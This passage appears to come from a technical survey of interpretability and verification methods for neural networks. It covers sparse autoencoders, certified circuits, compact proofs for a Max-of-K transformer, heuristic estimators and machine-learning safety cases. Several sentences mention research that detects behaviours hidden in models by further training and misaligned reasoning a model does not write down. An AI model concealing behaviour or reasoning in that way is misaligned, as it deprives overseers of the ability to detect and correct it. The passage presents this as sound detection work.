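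These counts include explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons, so they overstate the number of different algorithms. The circuit search required only that a circuit give the right answers, so a completeness test would presumably have rejected many of the 85, as it rejects a circuit that contains only half of an OR gate. The test would not help narrow down the 159 placements, which had already passed a causal test.

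Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Every algorithm for XOR gives the same answers for inputs of 0 and 1, so an engineer who cares only about those inputs can use any of them. Someone who wants to predict how the network behaves with an input of 0.5, or after a neuron is damaged, needs to know which algorithm it follows.

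### Explaining a substitute for the network

Individual neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so combine unrelated concepts in one neuron. Researchers therefore train more readable networks, called replacement networks, to imitate part of a model, and study them in its place.

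A sparse autoencoder is a replacement network that tries to reproduce a list of activations $h$:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}\big) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

The output of $\phi$ has many more entries than $h$, but after training, $\phi$ sets all but a few of them to zero for any given input. Each entry serves as a feature, and software labels it by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to reproduce the output an MLP computes from $h$.

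If the imitation is poor, the labelled features may describe a computation that the original network does not perform. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its tools can introduce such artefacts. It also took people a few hours to understand the circuits the tools revealed, even for prompts of tens of words.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) tested whether a sentence's active features stay the same when its wording changes. In one example, the strongest features were about culturing a pathogen, but replacing a word with a synonym made the strongest features about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

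The table compares the 20 strongest features before and after each paraphrase using the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The index is averaged over the layers of five models, all with sparse autoencoders.

| Model | One word replaced with a synonym | All content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
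| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.78 means about 18. So swapping in a single synonym left most of the strongest features in place on average. Ladner and Althoff report a 73 per cent drop for such changes, but that figure is for the worst layer of GPT-2. Rephrasing the whole sentence left only about five of GPT-2's 20 features in place.

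The features can change even if the replacement network is faithful. The underlying model changed its next-token prediction on 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement would have to reflect any change in the model's computation. Dictionary synonyms can also change a sentence's meaning, as the "culture" example suggests.

Ladner and Althoff therefore measured faithfulness directly by adapting the verifiers that prove robustness. For each layer, they built a combined network that outputs the difference between the original computation and its imitation. The verifier bounded that difference for every point in a region that contained the paraphrases. In an early layer of GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder's error stayed below 1 for every activation, about as much as paraphrasing changed the model's own activations. The bounds were larger in later layers. Attacks found larger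 actual errors there too, so the increase was not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

Training a sparse autoencoder with the verifier's limits in mind reduced the proven error by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active under every allowed change. Each proof also covers only one layer, because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model.

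### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from February 2026 respond to the fragility of circuits with proofs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the choice of examples. Researchers who search for a "crocodile" circuit start with a set of crocodile pictures, and replacing a few of them can produce a different circuit. The remedy applies the idea of randomized smoothing to the set of examples:

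1. Make many random copies of the set, deleting each example with a fixed probability.
2. Search for a circuit with each copy.
3. Keep the components that nearly all the searches include, and leave out those on which the searches disagree.

With the settings used for images, each example has a 60 per cent chance of deletion, and a component needs to appear in more than 95 per cent of the searches. If one example is replaced, the search result stays the same in the 60 per cent of copies that don't include it. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 40 points, to no less than 55 per cent, which is still a majority. If two examples are changed, both are missing from only 36 per cent of copies, so this argument no longer guarantees a majority. The certificate therefore covers only one added, removed or replaced example. Larger sets of examples allow more deletions, and the largest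 certificate covered 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For name completion in GPT-2, they reached 100 per cent accuracy with 12.9 per cent of the connections, compared with 30 per cent for the uncertified method. The image results measure accuracy rather than faithfulness to the network. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network 7 per cent, so the circuits do not faithfully represent what the network does with those pictures. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so one that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100 per cent on crocodiles.

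A stable circuit can also rely on a spurious cue if the cue appears in every example. The method helped with less consistent cues, such as hands and wrists in images of digital watches, by leaving out neurons that responded to them.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a form of faithfulness. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether the outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount for every input in a region. Their program removes one component at a time and restores it if the proof fails. The table compares the resulting circuits with those the same search found when it checked only sample inputs.

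| Task | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful across the region | Components, sampled → proven | Time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet images | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits stayed faithful, but they had a few extra components. The sampled search took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit stays faithful when the parts of the network outside it take any value in a range, so the result depends less on the choice of ablation.

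Removing components one at a time does not always give the smallest circuit. Suppose a network should output $x_2$, and a circuit computes it as $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. Removing any one term gives the wrong answer, so the circuit seems minimal. But the two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so removing both still gives $x_2$. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions that rule out such cases.

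Their method depends on verifiers, so their experiments used small image networks. Anani and colleagues' method works on larger models but guarantees only that the circuit stays the same. Neither method compares the network with a specification.

### Reading the neurons directly

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the case for replacement networks in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can mostly understand a network's own neurons, though he calls this a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. If he is right, researchers can avoid a replacement network's errors by studying the original network.

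In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the evangelist is John. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

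An explanation can still be long even if the neurons in it are understandable. Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matter for any one token. Its figures come from one model, in which keeping about 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports the share of neurons needed in 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so someone explaining a single prediction of the larger model would have far more to read.

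Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. Because of this redundancy, ablating a single neuron can fail to reveal its role even when each neuron is interpretable, as in the OR gate.

Neurons are already useful for narrower purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. An engineer can check such a discovery by testing the model's behaviour, without a complete account of how the model works.

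Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more attention to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

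## Turning a circuit explanation into a proof about accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned circuit explanations into proofs about accuracy for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers call this task Max-of-K, with K = 4 here.

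The specification is complete, because anyone can work out the right answer for every input. There are only $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough to test every one, so Gross and colleagues could compare each proven bound with the true accuracy. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, using less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs, and the networks' true accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent.

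### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one attention head and no MLP. At the last of the four positions, the head gives the four numbers weights that add up to 1. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1. For the input (20, 30, 25, 31), the 31 therefore gets about 77 per cent of the weight, the 30 gets about 22 per cent, and the other two get almost none.

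The head then copies, meaning that attention weight on a number raises that number's score as an answer, so 31 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

Two other influences are weak: the order of the numbers, and a direct path through which the last number affects the scores without passing through the head.

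### Fewer cases to check

Knowing this structure, Gross and colleagues could prove things about many inputs by checking a few. Take an input with largest number $m$, last number $q$, and two others, $x$ and $y$. Ignoring the small effects of order, the network's lead for $m$ over some wrong answer is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, plus a constant from the direct path. Multiplying the lead by a suitable positive number turns it into a plain sum, with one term for each number:

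$$F(m)+F(q)+F(x)+F(y)$$

This sum is also the average of two others:

$$\tfrac12\big[F(m)+F(q)+2F(x)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(m)+F(q)+2F(y)\big]$$

The first bracket belongs to the input $(m,x,x,q)$ and the second to $(m,y,y,q)$. If both brackets are positive, so is their average. A network that answers these two inputs correctly must therefore also answer $(m,x,y,q)$ correctly.

The proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are about 87,000 ways to choose the largest, the last and one other, and each choice needs only a few checks. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof, because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It took about $2^{25}$ arithmetic operations (34 million), compared with $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) for trying every input.

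The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31 per cent. This is below the true figure partly because the argument works in only one direction. If a network fails on (50, 49, 49, 20), the proof can't count (50, 49, 3, 20) as correct, even if the network gets it right.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

A proof can't replace the parts outside a circuit with average values or values from other inputs, as an ordinary ablation does, because the real values might be less favourable. Gross and colleagues instead give each unexplained part the value least favourable to the correct answer. In the cubic proof, for instance, they assume the numbers come in the worst possible order. If the correct answer still scores highest, it will do so whatever values the unexplained parts actually take.

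Shorter proofs need more of these assumptions. To avoid checking every group of three numbers, Gross and colleagues treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the head copies the most harmful of them. If another number is too close to the largest, they count the model's answer as wrong. They also assume the worst case for the direct path instead of checking which number came last.

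| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Shorter than cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with parts that share an input bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplified direct path, with a crude limit on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The limit in the fourth row is too low because the worst cases for the two parts can't occur together. As in interval propagation, bounding the parts separately combines values that no single input produces. Gross and colleagues remove much of this shortfall by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before bounding either.

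The last row guarantees correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The networks' accuracy had not dropped, so the near-zero figure is due only to the crude treatment of the error.

Trying every input soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. For 20 numbers it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average. But the networks' accuracy, estimated by random sampling, was about 99.5 per cent, and a sample of 10,000 lists would give a margin of error of only 0.14 percentage points. An engineer who wants only the overall accuracy would do better to use sampling.

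The proof also avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, and it treats groups of inputs separately, so an engineer can recalculate the guarantee for a different mix of lists. The new guarantee could be much lower if that mix has more lists from groups for which the proof failed. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves out the rounding errors that can invalidate robustness certificates.

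### The bound as a grade for the explanation

If an explanation captures what a network does, the worst-case assumptions about what it leaves out loosen the accuracy bound only a little. Gross and colleagues therefore propose using the tightness of the bound to grade the explanation.

They tested this on the claim that attention depends only on the size of each number. If that claim is true, a single pattern should account for nearly all of the table of attention scores. In the average network, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. For one type of proof that keeps only the main pattern, networks with a higher ratio between these strengths tended to have higher accuracy bounds, and the ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. A ratio of 750 rather than 500 went with a bound about 5 percentage points higher, as a share of true accuracy.

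The grade has to account for the proof's length, because trying every input gives a perfect bound without requiring any understanding. Across all 102 of the paper's proof strategies, those that used more understanding gave weaker bounds on accuracy because they were also shorter.

A low bound may also reflect a clumsy proof built from a good explanation. A high grade means that the explanation accounts for the network's accuracy, but another explanation might do so equally well.

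### How small errors add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. Gross and colleagues multiplied these together and then simplified the result, which caused little error. When they instead simplified the four tables separately, each error was also small, but they didn't know how the errors combined and had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

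Unrelated errors usually cancel to a large extent, as random changes to an image's pixels do. But a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can rule it out, and there may be no short reason why it doesn't happen.

The problem is likely to be much worse in large networks. Gross and colleagues could avoid it by multiplying the tables out in full, though this makes the proof longer. In a deep network, nonlinear steps separate the layers, so their tables can't be multiplied into one. Each layer can also magnify the errors it receives, which is why multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives such large limits.

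### Other small tasks

Gross and colleagues' networks had no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 becomes 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had described the step between them only by running the network on every input.

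Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is a whole number times $2\pi/59$. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network computes the right side for four values of $k$ and adds the results.

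A standard argument limits the error of such rectangles using only their positions, their widths and the steepness of the curve. Computing the limit takes time that grows with the number of neurons, not the number of possible inputs. As a share of the quantity being approximated, the proven limits were 0.48 to 0.70 and the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. A limit below 1 is informative, but these were 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They also apply only to the MLP's output, so they don't guarantee accuracy.

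Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guarantees of accuracy. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and have to output the result of applying both. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its lead for the right answer. The idealised network is so symmetrical that one run settles this for all 14,400 inputs.
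3. Limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct if the lead is larger than that limit.

This guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, although every network was 100 per cent accurate. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the terms it requires. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without a known departure was 91.7 per cent.

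The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for trying every input, so it saved little time at this size. It was mainly useful for comparing explanations. A proof built from an earlier account of the same kind of network, based on cosets, which are subsets of the reorderings, guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent every time. Wu and colleagues caution that this is only weak evidence against that account, because they may have made unnecessarily harsh assumptions in turning it into a proof. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation.

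In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science. They call compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the reordering study, so this assessment is not independent.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the Max-of-K study, considers proofs unworkable for large networks in the long run. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes treating the unexplained parts of a network as typical instead of assuming the worst about them. This gives an estimate of the network's accuracy, without a guarantee.

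Mathematicians often reason this way. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Without calculating any of them, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. If the first digit turns out to be 5, the estimate should change to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

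A heuristic estimator would be an algorithm that does this for any mathematical quantity. Given a description of the quantity and a list of arguments about it, the algorithm would return a best guess. It would treat two parts as independent unless an argument showed a connection between them. Its estimates would also be consistent with any proofs among the arguments, so if one proved a lower limit, the estimate would not fall below it.

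Christiano and colleagues add that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any errors it predicted. Nobody has yet found a general algorithm with all the desired properties, and the paper shows that one natural version of the requirement is computationally intractable even for a fairly simple class of problems.

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu built an estimator specifically for the Max-of-K network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to the Alignment Research Center, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. Wu estimates a quantity slightly different from accuracy, the average probability the network gives to the right answer, and only for lists without repeated numbers.

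The Center grades these explanations by adding up surprise, measured in bits. As with proofs, the best explanation is short and leaves little unexplained. For example, a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite output to the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

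An engineer who relies on an estimate instead of a proof gives up the one-sided guarantee. If a proof shows that accuracy is at least 95 per cent, the true figure can't be 90. An estimate of 95 per cent can be too high, and it may change whenever someone finds a connection that the estimator missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical failure that needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The estimated failure rate is $10^{-18}$. But if the conditions in fact always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

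Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has judged its estimators against random sampling. It wants an estimator that reads the weights and is at least as accurate, on average, as running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for networks with random, untrained weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the software.

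The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Running a network $N$ times reveals almost nothing about failures much rarer than one in $N$. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30 per cent. It does not yet work for trained networks, because training creates patterns that the method does not account for. If it did, it would help with requirements such as at most one failure in a million. The Center had earlier reported partial progress on networks with a single hidden layer in which only the output weights had been trained.

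### The need for a complete specification

An accuracy proof gives a lower bound on a network's expected score over a whole distribution $D$, whereas a robustness certificate covers a small region around one input. A held-out test can support the same kind of claim, but only with statistical confidence. A proof requires mathematical definitions of $D$ and the score $s$. For Max-of-K, $D$ gives every list of four numbers the same probability, and $s$ checks whether the output is the largest number in the list.

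For most real tasks, such as reading medical scans, nobody can write down these definitions. A hospital could define $D$ as its 10,000 labelled scans, but then running the network on them would give its exact accuracy without a proof. It would still be uncertain how well the scans represent future patients, and no analysis of the weights can settle that.

Heuristic estimators need the same definitions. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Part of the plan is a mathematically defined function that scores the quality of the model's outputs or of the resulting states of the world.

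## Combining several kinds of evidence in a safety argument

A car that brakes for pedestrians may rely on a network that has passed accuracy tests and checks on its data, and withstood attacks. Someone still has to decide whether those results show that the car is safe. Safety engineers set out the reasoning behind such a decision in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system in a stated setting. If the claim is about safety, they usually call the argument a safety case.

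Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages:

1. **Scope.** Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component, and where the system will operate.
2. **Requirements.** Turn these into requirements that someone can measure on the component's output.
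3. **Data.** Collect separate data for development, internal tests and final verification, and justify the choice.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and try it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Test it on data that had no influence on training, or prove properties of it.
6. **Deployment.** Install it in the system and test the two together.

In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. For the network, this means the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

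Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument that links the results to the safety claim and states the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that the requirements given to the component were correct. AMLAS leaves that to the safety case for the whole system, so a car can be unsafe even if the argument about its network is sound. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use.

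Evidence about a network cannot determine how low its failure rate has to be. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several principles that regulators use to decide this. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers.

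### Requirements for road vehicles and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is a specification for AI in safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO describes its main subject as machine learning in general, so it does not go into the details of deep neural networks.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that finds road signs. Developers have to trace each requirement on the network back to a safety need, justify their data, and give every test a pass mark. In the example, they use the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles to derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.

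How many signs the car will miss depends on whether the network's misses are independent, as well as on the 95 per cent figure. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of each sign and one detection is enough. If the misses were independent, the network would miss about one sign in 10 trillion in all ten frames. But if it misses signs because snow covers them, it will probably miss the same sign in every frame, and the car could fail to notice as many as one sign in 20.

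Rules for aircraft are less settled. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but so far only supervised and unsupervised learning. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Developers can also consult EASA's concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue dates from March 2024.

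### Results that share a fault

A network might tell stars from moons by which corner of the picture they are in. If every test picture fits that rule, the network gets a perfect score, a pruned copy that keeps the rule does too, and a circuit that computes the rule reproduces all the network's answers. All three tests used the same faulty pictures, so an engineer who listed them as three independent successes would overstate the evidence. On pictures with the corners swapped, the network and its pruned copy would get every answer wrong, but the circuit would still match the network.

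A fault shared by several tests can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose each of three tests would wrongly pass a bad network 10 per cent of the time. If those mistakes were unrelated, a bad network would pass all three only once in 1,000 cases. If they all came from the same faulty pictures, it would pass all three once in ten cases, so the second and third tests would add nothing.

Using fresh examples for each test helps only if the new examples don't have the same fault as the old ones. Wrong labels can also be a shared fault, because accuracy tests, attacks and comparisons between groups may all rely on the same labels.

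### How much a second argument adds

Littlewood and Wright studied this problem mathematically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). Their example is a software-based safety system that should fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One line of argument, or "leg", is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, which is close to what the rule of three would require if adapted from 95 to 99 per cent confidence. The other leg is a proof that the system meets its specification.

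The specification used in the proof might be wrong, and so might the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is right. If the same misunderstanding lies behind both errors, a faulty system can pass its tests and also be proved to meet its specification.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's calculations, an expert initially gives the specification a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The expert gives the system a 50 per cent chance of being flawless if the specification is right and a 20 per cent chance if it is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume that a proof against a correct specification is infallible. They also make worst-case assumptions about mistakes, namely that every system passes a proof against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never detects a failure.

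The table gives the probability of each way both legs could succeed. The two columns differ in whether the oracle is right when the specification is wrong.

| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification right, system flawless | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Specification wrong, system flawless anyway | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Specification wrong, system flawed but passes everything | 0.029 | 0.16 |
| Part of the previous row with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.059 |
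| **Remaining doubt about the claim** | **0.022%** | **9.8%** |

The remaining doubt is the fourth row divided by the sum of the first three. The expert's doubt about the specification is 20 per cent in both columns, but the doubt about the safety claim is more than 400 times as large when the two mistakes always occur together.

With other starting beliefs, each leg of the argument alone left 12 per cent doubt, and the two together left 4.5 per cent. The second leg therefore reduced the doubt, but not to the 1.4 per cent given by multiplying the two doubts.

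Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which adding a successful proof to successful tests reduced confidence from 99.96 to 96.7 per cent. The expert in this case thought the system was unlikely to be flawless, and a flawed system would almost certainly fail a proof against a correct specification. A successful proof therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Dependence between the testing and proof legs is the more practical concern, because testers and proof-writers often work from the same documents.

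A later paper, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, starts from the point that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. An engineer can handle the remaining doubt conservatively by assuming the worst about it. With 4.5 per cent doubt that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the worst case is a system that always fails if the claim is false. The chance that it fails the next time it is needed is then at most

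$$0.955 \times 0.001 + 0.045 \approx 0.046$$

Almost all of this 4.6 per cent comes from doubt about the claim. Tightening the claim to one failure in a million would barely change the total unless the doubt also shrank.

### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

Dong and colleagues combine robustness tests with information about how often the network meets each kind of input. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

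$$\lambda = \sum_i q_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate inside that cell, and $\lambda$ is the overall failure rate. The formula has the same form as the one for overall accuracy across groups.

They first apply it to points in a square, each labelled red or green. The closest points of different colours are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, which is small enough that each cell should have a single right answer. They estimate each $q_i$ from the density of the recorded points, and each $\lambda_i$ by running the network on random points in the cell. If a cell contains points of both colours, they assume the network always fails there.

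An example with invented figures shows how much an untested cell can matter. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector meets three kinds of conditions, each far broader than a real cell would be.

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 95% | 0.01% | 0.95 |
| Night, dry road | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| Night, flooded road | 0.1% | Never tested | Unknown |

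The tested conditions contribute 1.44 failures per 10,000 inputs. The total depends on what the engineer assumes about flooded roads.

| Assumption about flooded roads | Total failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| The detector never fails | 1.44 |
| It fails as often as on dry roads at night | 1.45 |
| It fails half the time | 6.44 |
| It always fails | 11.44 |

Flooded roads, which nobody tested, make up one input in 1,000, but they can raise the total failure rate eightfold. To meet a requirement of at most 2 failures per 10,000 inputs, the detector must fail on less than 5.6 per cent of inputs from flooded roads. Taking the other figures as exact, 52 tests on flooded roads without a failure would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. Testing random inputs instead would take about 52,000 tests to include 52 from flooded roads. The one in 1,000 share is also an estimate, and it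 could be badly wrong if the recorded data contain no flooded roads.

For an empty cell, Dong and colleagues run the network on random inputs from the cell and treat its most common answer as the right one. This is risky because it assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If the detector gave the same wrong answer throughout the flooded cell, this method would estimate a failure rate of zero there, and the total would be 1.44 instead of the true 11.44. A more cautious safety argument would assume that the network always fails in an empty cell until someone has tested that cell. A robustness certificate could replace the random trials within a cell, but it wouldn't show which answer is right.

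They also assume that the errors in the cell estimates are independent. If 62,500 equally likely cells each had a standard error of 1 percentage point, independent errors would mostly cancel, and the total would have a standard error of 0.004 points. If one faulty camera or labelling rule caused all the errors, the total's standard error would still be 1 point.

Photographs have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each photograph into a shorter list of features, estimate which regions are common, and test a sample of regions around the recorded photographs. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves most possible inputs unexamined.

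### A safety case for automatic braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar reports an object ahead, a network with about 7.5 million weights decides whether the camera shows a pedestrian. A second network rejects objects that look unlike the training data.

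Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new simulated images.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

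The detector alone produced too many false detections, which could make a car brake for no reason. The filter solved that problem but increased missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All four results were still within the limits.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of conditions such as speed and distance. The car met the requirement to start braking in all 25, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed before the impact. In another 13 scenarios, the car correctly ignored objects such as cones and cubes.

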